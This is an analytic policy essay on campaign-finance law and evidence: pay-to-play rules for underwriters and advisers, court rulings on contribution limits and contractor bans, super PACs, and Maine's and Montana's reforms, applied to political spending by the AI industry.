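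So favouritism is the most likely explanation for the gains from split contributions, but the number of cases is small. The data also miss some contributions, because firms didn't have to report an employee's contribution if it was within the limit and the employee could vote for the candidate. Some of the "similar firms" may therefore have split contributions without reporting them.

Estimates of what contributions earn vary enormously. Liu and Wang estimate that split contributions brought in $44.7 million in extra fees, more than $800 for each of the roughly $54,000 contributed in the 43 cases. Liu, studying local governments, found that each $1,000 contributed was associated with $1,270 in extra pay for the underwriter, which still had to do the work. Neither ratio is a reliable measure of what a contribution was worth.

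The study's biggest limitation is that it has no data from before 1994. Its results show that G-37 didn't eliminate favouritism, but not how much the rule reduced it. For example, if a donor typically gained two points of market share after the rule, Liu and Wang would have found those two points whether the earlier gain was five points or two. In the first case, the rule would have removed more than half of the advantage, and in the second it would have achieved nothing.

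The underwriters reported only $623,000 in contributions to candidates from 1999 to 2013, which is very little for an industry that earned billions in fees from these governments. The rule may be the reason, but without earlier figures for the same firms, nobody can say how much contributions fell.

### Routes round the rules

The simplest way round the limit is to split a contribution among employees. The average split contribution in Liu and Wang's data was about what five employees could give at $250 each. If the five gave independently, they broke no rule, and regulators would have to prove that they hadn't. Only a limit of zero would fully prevent splitting, but it would also stop employees from giving even a token amount to a neighbour's campaign.

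Firms can also give to a political party. Under G-37, a contribution to a state party doesn't trigger a time-out unless the donor earmarks it for a particular candidate. Underwriters reported $4.8 million in party contributions from 1999 to 2013, nearly eight times what they gave to candidates. Liu and Wang found no gain in business afterwards, but that doesn't show the contributions had no effect. The firms that gave to parties already had more than twice the market share of similar firms, and they may have been paying to keep business rather than to win it. If so, their market share would have stayed steady even if the contributions worked.

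Regulators made underwriters disclose their party contributions and banned them from soliciting or coordinating other people's payments to parties in places where the underwriters had or wanted government business. The SEC proposed a similar ban for investment advisers in 2009 and kept it in the final rule. Underwriters' party contributions fell from $923,000 in 2002 to $32,000 in 2009. The original rule for underwriters, G-37, was already eight years old in 2002, so it can't fully explain the drop.

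Underwriters can also get round the rules through bond ballot campaigns. Many local governments need voters' approval before they borrow. An underwriter can help pay for the campaign for a "yes" vote and then hope to sell the bonds. The money goes to a ballot committee rather than an official's campaign, so it doesn't trigger a time-out, even if the official badly wants the measure to pass. The MSRB requires underwriters to disclose these contributions but hasn't banned contributors from underwriting the bonds that follow. A ban would be harder to justify than one on contributions to officials, because voters decide whether to borrow, although they don't choose the underwriter.

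Paid consultants gave regulators more trouble. Brown describes how underwriters began hiring them after G-37 took effect to lobby officials for negotiated business. A consultant could contribute to the official without counting as part of the firm. In 1996 the MSRB adopted Rule G-38, which made underwriters disclose whom they hired, and in 1999 it made them disclose the consultants' political contributions too. Disclosure evidently wasn't enough, because in 2005, 11 years after G-37 took effect, the MSRB barred underwriters from paying outside consultants to seek bond business.

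Fund managers pay middlemen called placement agents to bring in pension funds as investors. The SEC first proposed to ban advisers from paying any third party to seek government clients. The final rule allowed payments to brokers and others subject to their own pay-to-play rules, so an adviser can't get round the rule just by having a placement agent make the political contributions.

Hong and colleagues point out that the SEC's plan to repeal the adviser rule would also remove these restrictions. Simpson Thacher adds that advisers would no longer have to keep records of what they pay people to solicit government clients, although the brokers' own rule would remain. This part of the repeal is the hardest to defend on the SEC's stated grounds. Paying a placement agent isn't political speech, and hidden payments to middlemen were central to the scandals that led to the rule.

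### Lithuania's ban on corporate donations

Lithuania banned all corporate political donations in 2012. In *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, Baltrunaite (2020) compared past donors with other companies before and after the ban to test whether donations had helped companies win public contracts. The donors' chance of winning a government tender fell by five percentage points relative to the others.

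This design includes data from before the ban, which avoids the main problem with Liu and Wang's study. It also covers many kinds of contracts, not just those for financial services. If donors had been winning contracts because they were better companies, they should have kept winning them after the donations stopped.

Baltrunaite concluded from the bids and margins of victory that donors may have received inside information about the auctions. A company that knows its rivals' offers can bid just low enough to win. In the American bond market, contributions seemed to bring no advantage in competitive sales, but the Lithuanian results suggest that competitive bidding protects the public only if officials keep the bids secret.

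Companies could still have used their owners' personal money. According to International IDEA's *Is there a ban on donations from corporations with government contracts*, Lithuanian law now allows only individuals to donate to campaigns. The fall in donors' success suggests that personal donations didn't fully replace the companies' money, at least at first. Other countries may not get the same result, especially where companies can support candidates through outside groups.

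### Why lawmaking may be different

The evidence supports restricting political contributions from firms that seek government contracts. Where officials can choose the contractor, contributions often help firms win business, and restrictions seem to weaken that link even though firms find ways round them. There is less evidence that restrictions get the public better terms, and most of it concerns bond fees.

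These findings also count against the SEC's case for repeal. The SEC (2026) considers the existing laws on fraud and advisers' duties "likely sufficient" to deal with pay-to-play. Most of those laws already applied between 2001 and 2009, when advisers that made political contributions had a clear advantage in winning government clients.

The same restrictions may not work on legislation. A contract benefits one firm, so a government can punish that firm by withholding its fee. A federal law that overrode state AI rules would benefit every AI developer, including those that had made no political contributions, and the government would have no fee to withhold. A state comptroller may also be able to award a pension fund's contract alone, while a bill needs majorities in two chambers and usually the president's signature, so influencing one official is worth much less in Congress.

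Favouritism is also easier to detect in contracts than in legislation. Researchers can compare negotiated bond sales with competitive ones, or donors' success before and after a ban. Laws aren't awarded by competitive bidding, so there is no similar comparison for them. Some decisions in Congress do resemble contracts, such as a subsidy or an exemption that only one company can use. The finance rules are a better guide to those than to a general law on AI safety.

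## Corruption in constitutional law and who may be barred from giving

Courts might strike down a law that applied the finance industry's pay-to-play rules to AI firms. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court applies it to political contributions and election spending. A government that restricts contributions has to show that it is preventing corruption, which the Court defines much more narrowly than most people would. Under that definition, judges have repeatedly let governments restrict contributions by their own contractors, but they disagree about firms that a government regulates and doesn't buy from.

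### Contributions and spending in Buckley v. Valeo

The modern limits on campaign contributions followed a scandal over milk price supports. The Nixon administration had decided not to raise them, but President Nixon changed his mind after meeting dairy industry leaders. He told aides to get the dairymen to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase. Justice Elena Kagan describes these events in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). In 1974 Congress limited contributions to a federal candidate to $1,000 per election and also limited spending by candidates and their outside supporters.

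In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on campaign contributions but struck down limits on spending. The Court reasoned that a spending limit directly reduces how much people can say. A contribution limit restricts speech less, because the candidate decides what to say with the money and a donor who has reached the limit can still volunteer or speak in support of the candidate. Large contributions also carry more risk of corruption than spending does, because a candidate who needs money may trade an official act for it. Bribery was already a crime, but the Court said that bribery laws cover "only the most blatant and specific attempts" to influence government action with money.

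Courts therefore use two tests. A limit on independent spending must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. A limit on contributions needs a sufficiently important reason and must be "closely drawn" to avoid restricting people unnecessarily. The second test is easier to pass, and it applies even to complete bans on contributions, as Judge Merrick Garland pointed out in *Wendy Wagner v. Federal Election Commission* (2015). The Supreme Court used this test in 2003 to uphold the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates.

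### How the Court narrowed the meaning of corruption

For some time the Court also counted a donor's "undue influence" over an official's judgement as corruption. It relied partly on that idea in 2001, when it upheld limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates.

In McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission (2014), the Supreme Court struck down caps on the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and parties. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress could target only quid pro quo corruption, "a direct exchange of an official act for money", or the appearance of it. On this view, donors who get meetings or gratitude aren't corrupting anyone, because elected officials are supposed to respond to their supporters.

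In Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate (2022), the Court also demanded evidence. Federal law barred candidates from using more than $250,000 raised after an election to repay their own loans to their campaigns. The Court struck down the limit after the government couldn't point to an actual case of a corrupt deal, although the risk seems obvious because the money goes to the winner personally.

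On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule its 2001 decision and end the limits on coordinated party spending. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion for the Court accepted one possible reason for the limits, preventing donors from evading the cap on contributions to candidates by sending money through a party. But he found that federal law already protected against this through the cap itself, a rule that treats money earmarked for a candidate as a contribution to that candidate, and disclosure. He called the limits, as a fourth protection, "disproportionate". Kavanaugh also noted that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates, and that no evidence of corruption had emerged there.

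Kagan replied with some arithmetic. A donor can give a presidential candidate only $7,000 directly, but can write a single cheque to a joint committee of the candidate, the national party and 50 state parties:

$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300.

She argued that without the limits, the party can use most of this money to pay the candidate's bills, and the candidate can ask for it. Kavanaugh answered that any agreement to direct the money to one candidate would break the earmarking rule. The decision left in place the limits on individuals' contributions to candidates and parties, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) explains.

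### Why reducing capture is not an accepted reason

Regulatory capture and quid pro quo corruption overlap, but each can occur without the other. Suppose a senator votes for a harmful law that overrides state AI rules. If an AI executive promised her a contribution for that vote, this is both corruption and capture. If she met the executive because he was a donor, and he persuaded her, this is still capture, but the Court would not consider it corruption. If she sold her vote for a law that served the public, that would be corruption but not capture.

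A government can't restrict contributions to prevent donors from gaining access to officials, however good the evidence that contributions help them gain it. Kalla and Broockman's experiment on donors' access to Congress is therefore of little use in court.

A government also may not restrict political money to make people's influence more equal. In Buckley, the Court called that idea "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In 2008 it struck down a law that let candidates accept larger contributions if a rival spent heavily from personal wealth. In 2011 it rejected an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding to even out spending, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

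A valid anti-corruption law may still reduce capture as a side effect. But lawmakers would need evidence of corrupt exchanges, or a strong reason to expect them, and they should collect it before passing the law. In the 2026 case, Kavanaugh noted that Congress had first justified the party limits as a way to cut campaign spending, and he cited an earlier warning against reasons that a government invents after someone sues. A sponsor who announced that a bill was meant to reduce the AI industry's power would help the industry's lawyers challenge it.

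### Why courts upheld pay-to-play rules

Four federal appeals court rulings set out the case for restricting contractors' contributions. In Blount v. SEC (1995), the D.C. Circuit upheld Rule G-37 for municipal bond dealers. In Green Party of Connecticut v. Garfield (2010), the Second Circuit upheld Connecticut's ban on contributions by state contractors. The D.C. Circuit then upheld the federal contractor ban in Wagner v. FEC (2015) and FINRA's rule for brokers in New York Republican State Committee v. SEC (2019). The judges' reasoning has five main premises.

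Garland wrote that in contracting "there is a very specific quo", namely the award or renewal of the contract. A member of the general public who gives to a candidate usually has no such deal in mind. A contribution during contract negotiations also looks like a bribe, whether or not it is one, and the government may act to prevent that appearance.

The government doesn't have to prove that contributions bought contracts in the past. The record in Blount contained no specific example of an exchange, but the court said that "no smoking gun is needed" when the conflict of interest is plain, secrecy is likely and the rule is preventive. In the municipal bond market, a contribution usually buys a chance of serious consideration, so investigators could seldom trace it to a particular award.

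The later courts had more evidence. Connecticut's governor, John Rowland, resigned in 2004 amid allegations that he had accepted more than $100,000 in gifts and services from state contractors, and he pleaded guilty to federal charges the next year. Garland's opinion describes how Democratic Party agents in the 1930s told federal contractors to buy souvenir convention books at $250 each, in proportion to their government business. It also cites Representative Randy Cunningham, who admitted in 2005 to taking millions of dollars in bribes to influence defence contracts.

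Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the 2019 opinion, repeated Buckley's point that bribery laws don't prevent enough of this corruption. He added that ordinary contribution limits don't either, because the SEC knew of several cases in which contributions within those limits had influenced the choice of an adviser.

The restrictions leave people many other ways to take part in politics. Federal contractors may still volunteer, speak for candidates and host fundraisers, and the ban ends when their contract does. In Blount, the court thought G-37 restricted so little, for so short a time, that it passed even strict scrutiny.

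Finally, courts have allowed rules that cover some people and leave out others. Challengers objected that G-37 did not cover the chief executives of banks with bond departments, and that the federal ban did not cover the officers of companies with contracts. The courts replied that a government may deal with the worst part of a problem first. The challengers in the 2019 case complained that FINRA's rule could limit contributions to one candidate in a race but not to the rival. Ginsburg called this "a feature, not a flaw", because a candidate with no power over contracts cannot trade them for contributions.

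Wagner also rested on the view that contractors, like civil servants, should get their jobs on merit and that officials shouldn't be able to pressure them for money. This reasoning protects contractors as well as the public, but it applies only to people who work for the government.

### How secure these rulings are

In practice, the rules can be harsher than the opinions suggest. Opp's *Ending Pay-to-Play in the Municipal Securities Business* describes a Bank of America employee who in 2003 exceeded G-37's limits by $143.58 in supporting two candidates for the city council in Jacksonville, Florida, one of them his stepmother. Both candidates lost, but the bank had to withdraw from a $125 million bond sale. It seems very unlikely that such a small excess threatened the integrity of the sale.

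The challengers to FINRA's rule asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, arguing that the SEC had not identified one lawful contribution that, on its own, led to quid pro quo corruption, according to SCOTUSblog's *New York Republican State Committee v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. This was their best argument, because many of the pension scandals also involved secret payments. The Court declined the case in January 2020, leaving the rule in force without endorsing Ginsburg's reasoning.

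*Garfield* also shows how closely a ban has to match the evidence. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on contributions from contractors, prospective contractors, and their principals, spouses and dependent children, but struck down a similar ban for lobbyists (Genova Burns, *Green Party of Connecticut v. Garfield*, 2010). The state's recent scandals had involved contractors and not lobbyists, so the court thought a limit on lobbyists' contributions would be enough (City Ethics, *An Important Court Decision on Limiting and Banning Campaign Contributions*). For contractors, the court reasoned that even a very low limit would let some money reach candidates and keep up the appearance of corruption.

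The court also struck down Connecticut's bans on asking others to contribute. It treated such requests as political speech and applied strict scrutiny. But the D.C. Circuit has twice upheld the finance rules, which also restrict these requests. A new law that stopped AI executives from raising money for candidates would therefore be less certain to survive in court than one that only limited their own contributions.

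The 2026 decision gives challengers new arguments. Restrictions on contributions must now be "necessary" and not "disproportionate", while Garland asked only for a reasonable fit. He also drew support from the 2001 ruling that the Court has now overruled. But the core of Wagner looks safe because it concerns money that goes directly from a contractor to a candidate, with a contract at stake, and Kavanaugh's main objection was to a limit one step removed from any such deal. State experience also supports Wagner, since Garland counted at least 17 states with restrictions on contractors or licence holders, and several had adopted them after scandals.

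Contractors' contributions to parties are a harder case. Garland upheld that part of the ban because party agents had run the convention-book scheme. The Supreme Court has since stressed that a party, rather than the donor, decides how to use its money.

### What the federal contractor ban covers

The federal ban, which dates from 1940, prohibits anyone who has or is negotiating a federal contract from contributing to a party, committee or candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose". It lasts from the start of negotiations until the work is complete, and applies to contracts and contributions of any size.

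These words are broad enough that they may cover a contractor's gift to a 501(c)(4) group. The terms of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action therefore matter legally as well as politically. A gift restricted to public education is easier to defend than one the group could spend on elections.

The ban is much narrower in other ways. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces it, doesn't apply it to state and local elections. A company with a federal contract may still set up a PAC, and its officers, employees and shareholders may give their own money. Under the finance rules, by contrast, a firm can lose business because of an executive's personal contribution.

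A corporate group can also keep its contracts in a subsidiary. In 2012 the oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC while a subsidiary held federal contracts. The FEC dismissed a complaint about the donation because it regarded Chevron and the subsidiary as separate companies. An AI developer that sells to the government through a subsidiary might use the same defence, provided the donation came from the parent's own money.

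The FEC applies the ban to super PACs. In 2017 it fined Suffolk Construction, a building contractor, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to one. But Wagner doesn't settle whether this is constitutional. The D.C. Circuit's *Judgment* (2015) in that case covers only contributions by an individual contractor to a federal candidate or party. The plaintiffs had chosen not to challenge the ban as applied to companies or super PACs.

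### Firms that government regulates but doesn't buy from

Several states have banned contributions from industries they license. These bans are the closest legal precedents for a law aimed specifically at AI developers. The table compares three of them with the two bans in Garfield.

| Ruling | Who could not contribute | Evidence before the court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Party v. Garfield (2010) | Connecticut state contractors | Recent scandals involving contractors | Upheld |
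| Green Party v. Garfield (2010) | Connecticut lobbyists | Recent scandals, but none involving lobbyists | Struck down |
| Casino Association of Louisiana v. Foster (2002) | Louisiana casinos and their key people | The state's long history of gambling corruption | Upheld |
| Ball v. Madigan (2017) | Illinois medical cannabis businesses | Corruption in Illinois generally, but nothing specific to cannabis | Struck down |
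| Deon v. Barasch (2020) | Owners and key people of Pennsylvania casinos | Little to show that a limit would fail; most casino states had no such ban | Struck down |

Older rulings mostly favoured the states. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a ban on contributions by liquor licence holders in 1976, and a New Jersey court upheld one for senior casino employees in 1989. Louisiana's Supreme Court later upheld a ban on casino contributions in Foster. Two years before that ruling, a jury had convicted the state's former governor, Edwin Edwards, of extorting money from companies that wanted riverboat casino licences. The conviction gave Louisiana strong evidence that casinos and officials might make corrupt deals.

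The two later courts accepted that preventing corruption was a good enough reason to restrict contributions, but they found that the bans went too far. In Ball, a federal district court asked why Illinois had singled out medical cannabis when other regulated businesses could contribute. In Deon, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, found that the state had not adequately explained why it needed a complete ban when it could have capped contributions.

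The evidence explains part of the difference, since Louisiana's history was unusually bad. But the courts also differed in how much they trusted the legislature. The Louisiana court largely accepted the legislature's judgement that casino money was dangerous, while the Third Circuit wanted proof that weaker measures would fail. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision is much closer to the Third Circuit's approach, including in its use of other states' experience. A court would now probably ask for more evidence than Louisiana provided.

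Another important difference from AI is that firms in all these industries need a licence to operate. A casino, for example, can't open without one, and states often issue only a few. Granting a licence, like awarding a contract, is a government decision that is valuable to a single firm. AI developers generally don't need a federal licence to train or release a model, and the laws they most want to influence would apply to all of them.

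Supporters of a ban can answer with the milk scandal. The dairymen wanted a policy that would benefit their whole industry, not a contract, and the president put a price on it. That deal fits even the Court's narrow definition of corruption. If a vote on national AI rules is worth billions of dollars to a handful of developers, the temptation to make a similar deal may be greater than in most bond sales. Supporters could add that such deals are as hard to detect as those in Blount, where the court did not require direct evidence of corruption.

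Opponents have a stronger argument under current law. Nearly every business is regulated, so if regulation alone justified a ban, a legislature could stop any industry it disliked from contributing. The ACLU of Connecticut, part of the civil liberties group that challenged Connecticut's law, objected to bans that silence "certain voices". Congress responded to the milk scandal by limiting everyone's contributions rather than banning dairy farmers'. That limit still applies to AI executives, and supporters of a ban would have to show why $3,500 per election is too much from an AI executive but not from a banker or an oil company's president.

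### A developer with defence contracts and one without

Some AI developers are federal contractors as well as regulated firms. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A developer that holds such a contract directly may not give money to a federal candidate or party, and in the FEC's view it may not give to a super PAC either. But the ban doesn't cover company officers, so the developer's president could still give a super PAC $12.5 million of his own money. The present ban would therefore hardly affect Leading the Future, which individuals funded, even if every AI company had a defence contract.

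Congress could probably extend the restriction to executives' contributions to candidates. Blount upheld limits on contributions by employees of bond dealers, and Garfield upheld a ban on contributions by contractors' principals and their families. Garland thought Congress could reasonably have decided that covering everyone associated with a contractor would restrict too much speech, but he didn't say the Constitution barred Congress from covering them.

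The extension would be easiest to defend if it worked like the finance rules, which temporarily cut off a firm's government income. In an earlier case about the SEC's adviser rule, the Campaign Legal Center argued that the rule doesn't restrict giving, because it controls which firms may receive government business and so regulates the "quo" rather than the "quid". Courts still treat such rules as limits on contributions, but they are easier to justify than a ban with criminal penalties.

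Congress would also need to specify which officials the law covers. The president clearly qualifies, as head of the departments that award contracts. Including members of the committees that control defence spending would also make sense, given Cunningham's case. Including a junior member with no role in defence would be harder to justify, because the rule Ginsburg approved covered only officials with influence over the business at stake.

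Inaugural gifts might be the best target for a restriction. FINRA's rule already counts payments towards a winning official's transition or inauguration. No federal limit applies to these gifts, whereas in the 2026 case the government was adding a fourth protection to three existing ones.

This legal argument depends entirely on the contract. Congress would have to show that it was protecting defence purchasing, and evidence that AI firms' political spending had weakened safety laws wouldn't help its case. The restriction would also end some time after the contract did, even if the developer was still trying to influence the law.

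A developer that has no government contracts and isn't seeking any still can't contribute to federal candidates, because no corporation can. A ban on contributions by regulated AI companies would therefore add nothing at the federal level unless it also covered their executives, investors or PACs. With no payment to withhold from such a developer, the government would have to forbid the contributions outright or threaten to withdraw some other benefit. After Deon and the 2026 decision, a general ban of this kind would probably fail in court.

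A narrower law might survive. In 1993, Georgia's Supreme Court upheld a ban on contributions by insurance companies to candidates for state insurance commissioner, the official who regulates them. A state that elected its AI regulator could try a similar ban. Congress could also restrict contributions from a firm awaiting a decision about itself, such as an export licence for advanced chips or the settlement of an investigation. Like a contract, such a decision offers one firm a specific benefit that it could try to buy.

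Even so, appointed officials make most of these federal decisions, and the president who appoints them can accept only $3,500 per election from each donor. The AI industry's multimillion-dollar gifts go to super PACs, and the Court has said that independent spending carries less risk of a corrupt exchange.

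## Independent spending and the attempts to limit it

At the start of 2010, federal law barred companies and unions from spending their own money on advertisements for or against candidates, and nobody could give a political committee more than $5,000 a year. Two court rulings that winter removed both restrictions for spending independent of candidates. Under the old rules, Leading the Future could not have accepted $25 million from Marc Andreessen, though he could have spent the money on advertisements himself.

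### The two rulings of 2010

Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to show its film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries, but the law banned corporations from paying for this. In Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. It held that speech doesn't lose its constitutional protection because a corporation pays for it, and that independent spending doesn't cause the kind of corruption a government may prevent. The Court reasoned that a candidate who hasn't arranged an advertisement with the person paying for it has made no trade with that person, and that the advertisement may not even help the candidate.

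Two months later, in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for a group that planned only independent spending and wanted to accept gifts above the $5,000 limit. The judges reasoned that if the spending can't corrupt anyone, neither can the gifts that pay for it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) soon allowed companies and unions to give on the same terms, and groups funded this way became known as super PACs.

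The government didn't ask the Supreme Court to review the SpeechNow ruling on gifts, so the justices have never directly decided whether it was right. But in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC, the June 2026 case on party spending, the Court cited SpeechNow and described super PACs as having "a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money". That remark wasn't necessary to the decision and doesn't bind other courts, but six justices signed it.

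The law professor Lessig (2026) argues in *If not now, when?* that SpeechNow contains a logical mistake. Citizens United concerned the relationship between a candidate and the group that speaks, and the law keeps those two apart, but SpeechNow concerned the relationship between a candidate and a donor, who are mostly free to deal with each other. Suppose an investor offers to spend $10 million supporting a senator if she votes to override state AI laws. If he buys the advertisements himself at her request, the law treats the money as an illegal contribution, but if he gives it to a super PAC that has never spoken to her, the super PAC's advertisements still count as independent.

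The deal would be bribery either way, but in Buckley the Court accepted contribution limits because bribery laws catch only the most blatant cases. Lessig goes slightly too far in saying that federal law lets donors and candidates coordinate freely. A federal candidate may not ask anyone for more than $5,000 for a super PAC, although the donor can still make the offer.

### How independent the spending is

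Under FEC regulations, spending is coordinated if it is made "in cooperation, consultation or concert with" a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion. Under the detailed tests, less spending counts as coordinated than this definition suggests.

A campaign and a super PAC may hire the same advertising firm. This is a legal problem only if the firm uses or passes on important information about the campaign's plans, and the rule covers only the previous 120 days. The firm can protect itself with a written policy that separates the teams serving each client, but outsiders have few ways to check this.

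Candidates can also give super PACs instructions in public. Many post on their websites what particular voters need to hear, sometimes inside a red box, so campaign lawyers call the practice "redboxing". A super PAC may use this information because it is public. The candidate gets much of the benefit of a private meeting, which largely undermines the Court's point that uncoordinated advertisements may be of little use to a campaign. Since 2024 the FEC has also let campaigns plan door-to-door canvassing directly with outside groups.

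Threats don't require coordination. Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores could deter other legislators even if no one from the network speaks to them. Citizens United doesn't address this problem, because its reasoning concerns what a candidate might trade for helpful advertisements, while a threatened legislator is trying to avoid hostile ones. Privately demanding a particular vote might break bribery or extortion laws, but being known for attacking supporters of regulation does not.

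There is also some evidence of outright corruption. In 2023, a federal jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of Ohio's House, over a scheme in which the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates sent about $60 million to a 501(c)(4) group he controlled. The money helped elect his allies, and he helped pass a law worth more than $1 billion to the company's nuclear plants. Because Householder controlled the group, the case shows how easily a politician can misuse an outside group, not that truly independent spending corrupts. Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* refers to "countless examples" of corrupt exchanges involving super PACs. The public record contains far fewer prosecutions, although such deals are hard to detect.

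Stricter coordination rules would be the reform least likely to be struck down in court, because the Court has long allowed the government to treat coordinated spending as a contribution. The FEC could, for example, lengthen the 120-day period or treat redboxing as a request. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger coordination rules for AI money. These rules would apply to individuals as well as companies, but they would do nothing about threats or about donors who really act alone.

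### What happened after the ban ended

If independent spending had no influence on officials, lifting bans on it should not have changed policy. About half the states banned independent corporate spending before 2010, when Citizens United made those bans unenforceable. Researchers can therefore compare these states with the states that had no ban, before and after a change that no state legislature chose.

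*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compares the states that lost their bans with a combination of other states, weighted so that its policies had followed a similar path before the ruling. After the ruling, the states that had lost their bans adopted more business-friendly policies on issues that affect companies broadly. Policies that matter little to companies showed no such shift. A general move to the right should have affected both kinds of policy, so it is an unlikely explanation.

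*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 points or more in several states. A 4-point increase would change the winner in one race out of 25. The election results could explain part of the change in policy, since companies may have got friendlier laws by helping to elect different legislators rather than by pressing the same ones.

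La Raja and Schaffner (2014), by contrast, compared states with and without spending bans over several decades before Citizens United and found that bans had little effect on who won. Their finding and those of the later studies may both be right, because the large outside groups of the 2010s hardly existed in the earlier period. The main doubt about the later studies is timing. Republicans made big gains in state elections in November 2010 and then drew many of the new district maps. If the states that lost their bans were more exposed to that swing for other reasons, the later studies would overstate the effect of Citizens United.

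Even so, this is better evidence that political money changes policy than the studies of contributions and votes, which mostly found no effect. It applies best to Meta's state committees. It applies less to Leading the Future, because individuals could already spend without limit in every state before 2010.

### Spending through the parties

The 2026 ruling made parties a more useful route for donors. Until then, the most a national party committee could spend in coordination with a Senate candidate ranged from $130,600 to $4.07 million, depending on the state, and the limit for a House candidate was $130,600. Now it can spend any amount. Justice Kagan's dissent gives an example from the case, in which a campaign made its own advertisement and sent the invoice to the party, which replied that it would process it.

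The majority thought the old limits had weakened parties compared with outside groups. In the 2024 cycle, PACs raised more than $15.7 billion and parties $2.7 billion. Kagan answered that the Court's own rulings allowing super PACs had created this imbalance.

A wealthy AI donor can now give a joint fundraising committee up to $551,300 and expect much of it to cover a presidential candidate's expenses. But Andreessen's gifts to Leading the Future were about 45 times that amount. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract more money while super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups remain popular. A party can work directly with the candidate, but a super PAC can accept a cheque of any size, including from a company.

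Even after the ruling, outside groups such as super PACs are strictly banned from coordinating with candidates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it wasn't considering the limits on outside groups, and that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their own candidates. Kagan hinted that the Court could strike down those limits next. If it did, it would need a new reason for allowing unlimited spending, because the present one is that the spender and the candidate don't coordinate.

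### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, almost 75 percent of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on what any person or organisation may give a super PAC for spending on state and local candidates. The cap didn't limit what the super PAC could spend. Two Maine PACs sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the cap.

In *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine did not accept three arguments for the cap. The state and its allies first said that a candidate could trade an official act for a gift to a friendly super PAC, and they pointed to two criminal cases. The judge was willing to assume that this could happen, but under *Citizens United*, the risk from independent spending is too small to justify a limit, and a gift to the spender is one step further from the candidate. The state and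 its allies also said that the vote and a survey showed that the public saw large gifts as corrupt. The judge replied that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 2010. Finally, they said that the framers of the Constitution were also worried about officials who depend on donors instead of voters. The judge said that only the Supreme Court could accept that reason for a cap.

In the order, the judge only assumed that gifts to super PACs could corrupt, though Lessig, whose group Equal Citizens helped defend the law, says the judge acknowledged that they do. Lessig's distinction between donors and speakers is still a serious answer to the second step of the judge's reasoning. A donor may have talked to the candidate even if the super PAC hasn't, so having a super PAC between them doesn't necessarily make a deal less likely.

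The problem for Maine is that federal appeals courts in six circuits have ruled as the Maine judge did since Citizens United, and Alaska's supreme court agreed in 2021. The 2026 ruling on parties makes the state's task harder still, because the justices said that money passing through an independent organisation is less dangerous than a direct contribution, and that a donor's mere hope about how a party will use a gift isn't corruption. But they also treated the lack of corruption in states without party limits as evidence against those limits. By the same logic, proven cases of corruption through super PACs should count in favour of a cap, which could help Maine.

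The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). It does not appear to have ruled by early December. A decision for Maine would conflict with the other circuits' rulings and give the Supreme Court a strong reason to take the case.

Maine's cap is unusual because it covers individuals. Under a similar federal law, the lead committee's four main donors could have given it a combined $20,000 a year at most, instead of $75 million. Each could still buy advertisements alone, but would have to run the campaign and appear as its sponsor.

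### Montana and Hawaii: taking the power out of the charter

Montana banned corporate election spending for a century until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012, citing Citizens United. The state's new law is meant to achieve the same result on different legal grounds. States create corporations and decide what powers they have. Supporters argue that if a state never gives a corporation the power to spend on elections, the corporation has no such power for the First Amendment to protect.

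An early draft of the Montana plan revoked every power the state had granted to corporations and then gave back only those they need for business, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025). The draft also denied political spending power to companies from other states. The article says the plan would end anonymous political money in Montana, because 501(c) groups that hide their donors are usually corporations too.

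The first version failed when Montana's supreme court ruled that it put too many changes into one constitutional amendment, KPAX reported. The campaign then proposed an ordinary law, Initiative 194, which covers companies, non-profits, trusts, partnerships, trade associations and unincorporated associations (*Pagosa Daily Post's ‘Montana Plan’ Targeting Corporate Money in Politics Secures Enough Ballot Signatures*). A violator would forfeit all its privileges to do business in the state, according to Ballotpedia.

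Voters approved the initiative on 3 November 2026 with 65 percent of the vote. *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (Winger, 2026) reports that several non-profits and the state Republican Party sued the same day. The party says the law harms it, even though it isn't a corporation, because corporations often spend independently to support its candidates. The case, Frontier Institute v. Knudsen, was still at an early stage in mid-November.

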